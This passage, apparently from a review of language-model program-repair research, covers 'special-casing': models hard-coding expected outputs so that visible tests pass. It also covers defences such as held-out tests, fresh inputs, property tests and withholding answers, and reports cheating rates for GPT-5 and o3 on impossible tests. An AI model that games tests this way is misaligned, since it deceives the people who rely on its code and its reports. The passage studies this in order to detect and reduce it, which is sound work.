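| Adnan and Kuhn, BigCodeBench | All tests | The same tests |
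| Han and colleagues, BigCodeBench with all tests | All tests | The same tests |
| Self-Debugging and LDB, MBPP | One test | Two hidden tests as well |
| Zheng and colleagues, CodeContests | Public tests | Hidden tests as well |
| TraceRepair, Defects4J | Test results | Tests, then review by two researchers |

Special-casing could have contributed to GPT-4's unusually large gain from test results on TransCoder. If the final programs were available, researchers could easily check this by running them on new inputs and comparing their outputs with those of the original C++ functions.

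Special-casing could also affect Adnan and Kuhn's comparison between traces and resampling on BigCodeBench, because only the repair loop gave the model failing inputs and expected outputs. It could have inflated the total of 299 repairs with one trace but not the 227 from resampling. The 3% rate that Khalifa and colleagues found for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the models in both studies, suggests that special-casing would explain little of the gap. But that rate comes from HumanEval solutions written without repeated failures, and repeated failures might make special-casing more likely.

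On LiveCodeBench, 51.7% of the programs from the ordinary loop passed the public tests across all four Qwen2.5 models, but only 31.1% passed the hidden tests too. About 40% of the programs that passed the public tests therefore failed the hidden ones. Adnan and Kuhn did not inspect these programs for special-casing, and contest solutions often fail hidden tests because they miss an edge case.

With one trace, 52.1% passed the public tests and 34.3% passed all tests, so the gap shrank from 20.6 points to 17.8. The smaller gap doesn't show that traces reduce overfitting, because the 34.3% includes every success from the ordinary loop plus those from a second loop on the failed tasks, and therefore could only rise.

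### Held-out tests and fresh inputs

Held-out tests are the most direct check. If a program is wrong on a share q of possible inputs, the chance that n random inputs all miss the fault is:

(1 − q)ⁿ

A hard-coded answer usually leaves the original fault in place for almost every other input, so a few held-out tests should expose it. If an incomplete repair fails on only 5% of inputs, it would take 59 random tests to bring the chance of missing the failure below 5%. Tests chosen to cover edge cases can find the failure with fewer inputs, but someone has to identify those cases first.

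A held-out test can't guide the repair. Telling the model whether its program passed, as Adnan and Kuhn did, recovers some of that guidance without revealing an answer to copy. After many rounds, however, the loop has selected a program partly for passing the hidden tests, so an unbiased score requires another set of tests that the loop never uses.

A repair loop could instead generate new inputs for each round. A branch for [1, 2, 3, 4] doesn't help if the next test uses [2, 2, 5], so the model would have to keep adding branches. These tests are easy to generate when a reference program can supply the expected outputs, as in code translation, or when a slow but simple solution exists. Otherwise the model has to predict the outputs, and the tests may again be incorrect.

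Adding tests does not guarantee a better repair. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) added generated tests to repair runs on 224 Java bugs from Defects4J. The new tests changed some of the patches but were not effective at turning incorrect patches into correct ones. Those repair tools predate language models, which may make better use of a new failing test.

### Properties, withheld answers and permission to stop

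A test can check a property instead of a fixed output. For `sum_even`, joining two lists should give the sum of their separate results:

sum_even(a + b) = sum_even(a) + sum_even(b)

The hard-coded version breaks this rule because it returns 6 for [1, 2, 3, 4] but 1 for [1, 2] and 3 for [3, 4]. The version that drops repeats breaks it for [2] and [2]. But the version that adds only 2s and 4s satisfies the rule, and so does a function that always returns 0. Both violate another property, that appending an even number raises the result by that number. Properties can therefore replace a long list of expected outputs, but choosing them takes some thought, and a model that misunderstands the task may write the wrong ones.

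Another option is to show the model the failing input and the actual output or trace, but not the expected output. This removes the easiest answer to copy, but also information about the intended behaviour that the program can't supply. It also fails if the model can get the answer elsewhere. Codex could generate the expected outputs for its table of compiled programs with GCC, so it didn't need to be given them.

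Clearer instructions have fewer drawbacks. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% by telling it to stop and explain the problem if a test was inconsistent, instead of shaping its code to pass. With the same wording, o3 still cheated 33% of the time. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, letting a model end the task and request human help lowered the rate from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. This option also slightly reduced performance on the original tasks. These results cover all kinds of cheating on impossible tests, so they don't show how well the same instructions would prevent special-casing when the test is correct and the model can't find the fault.
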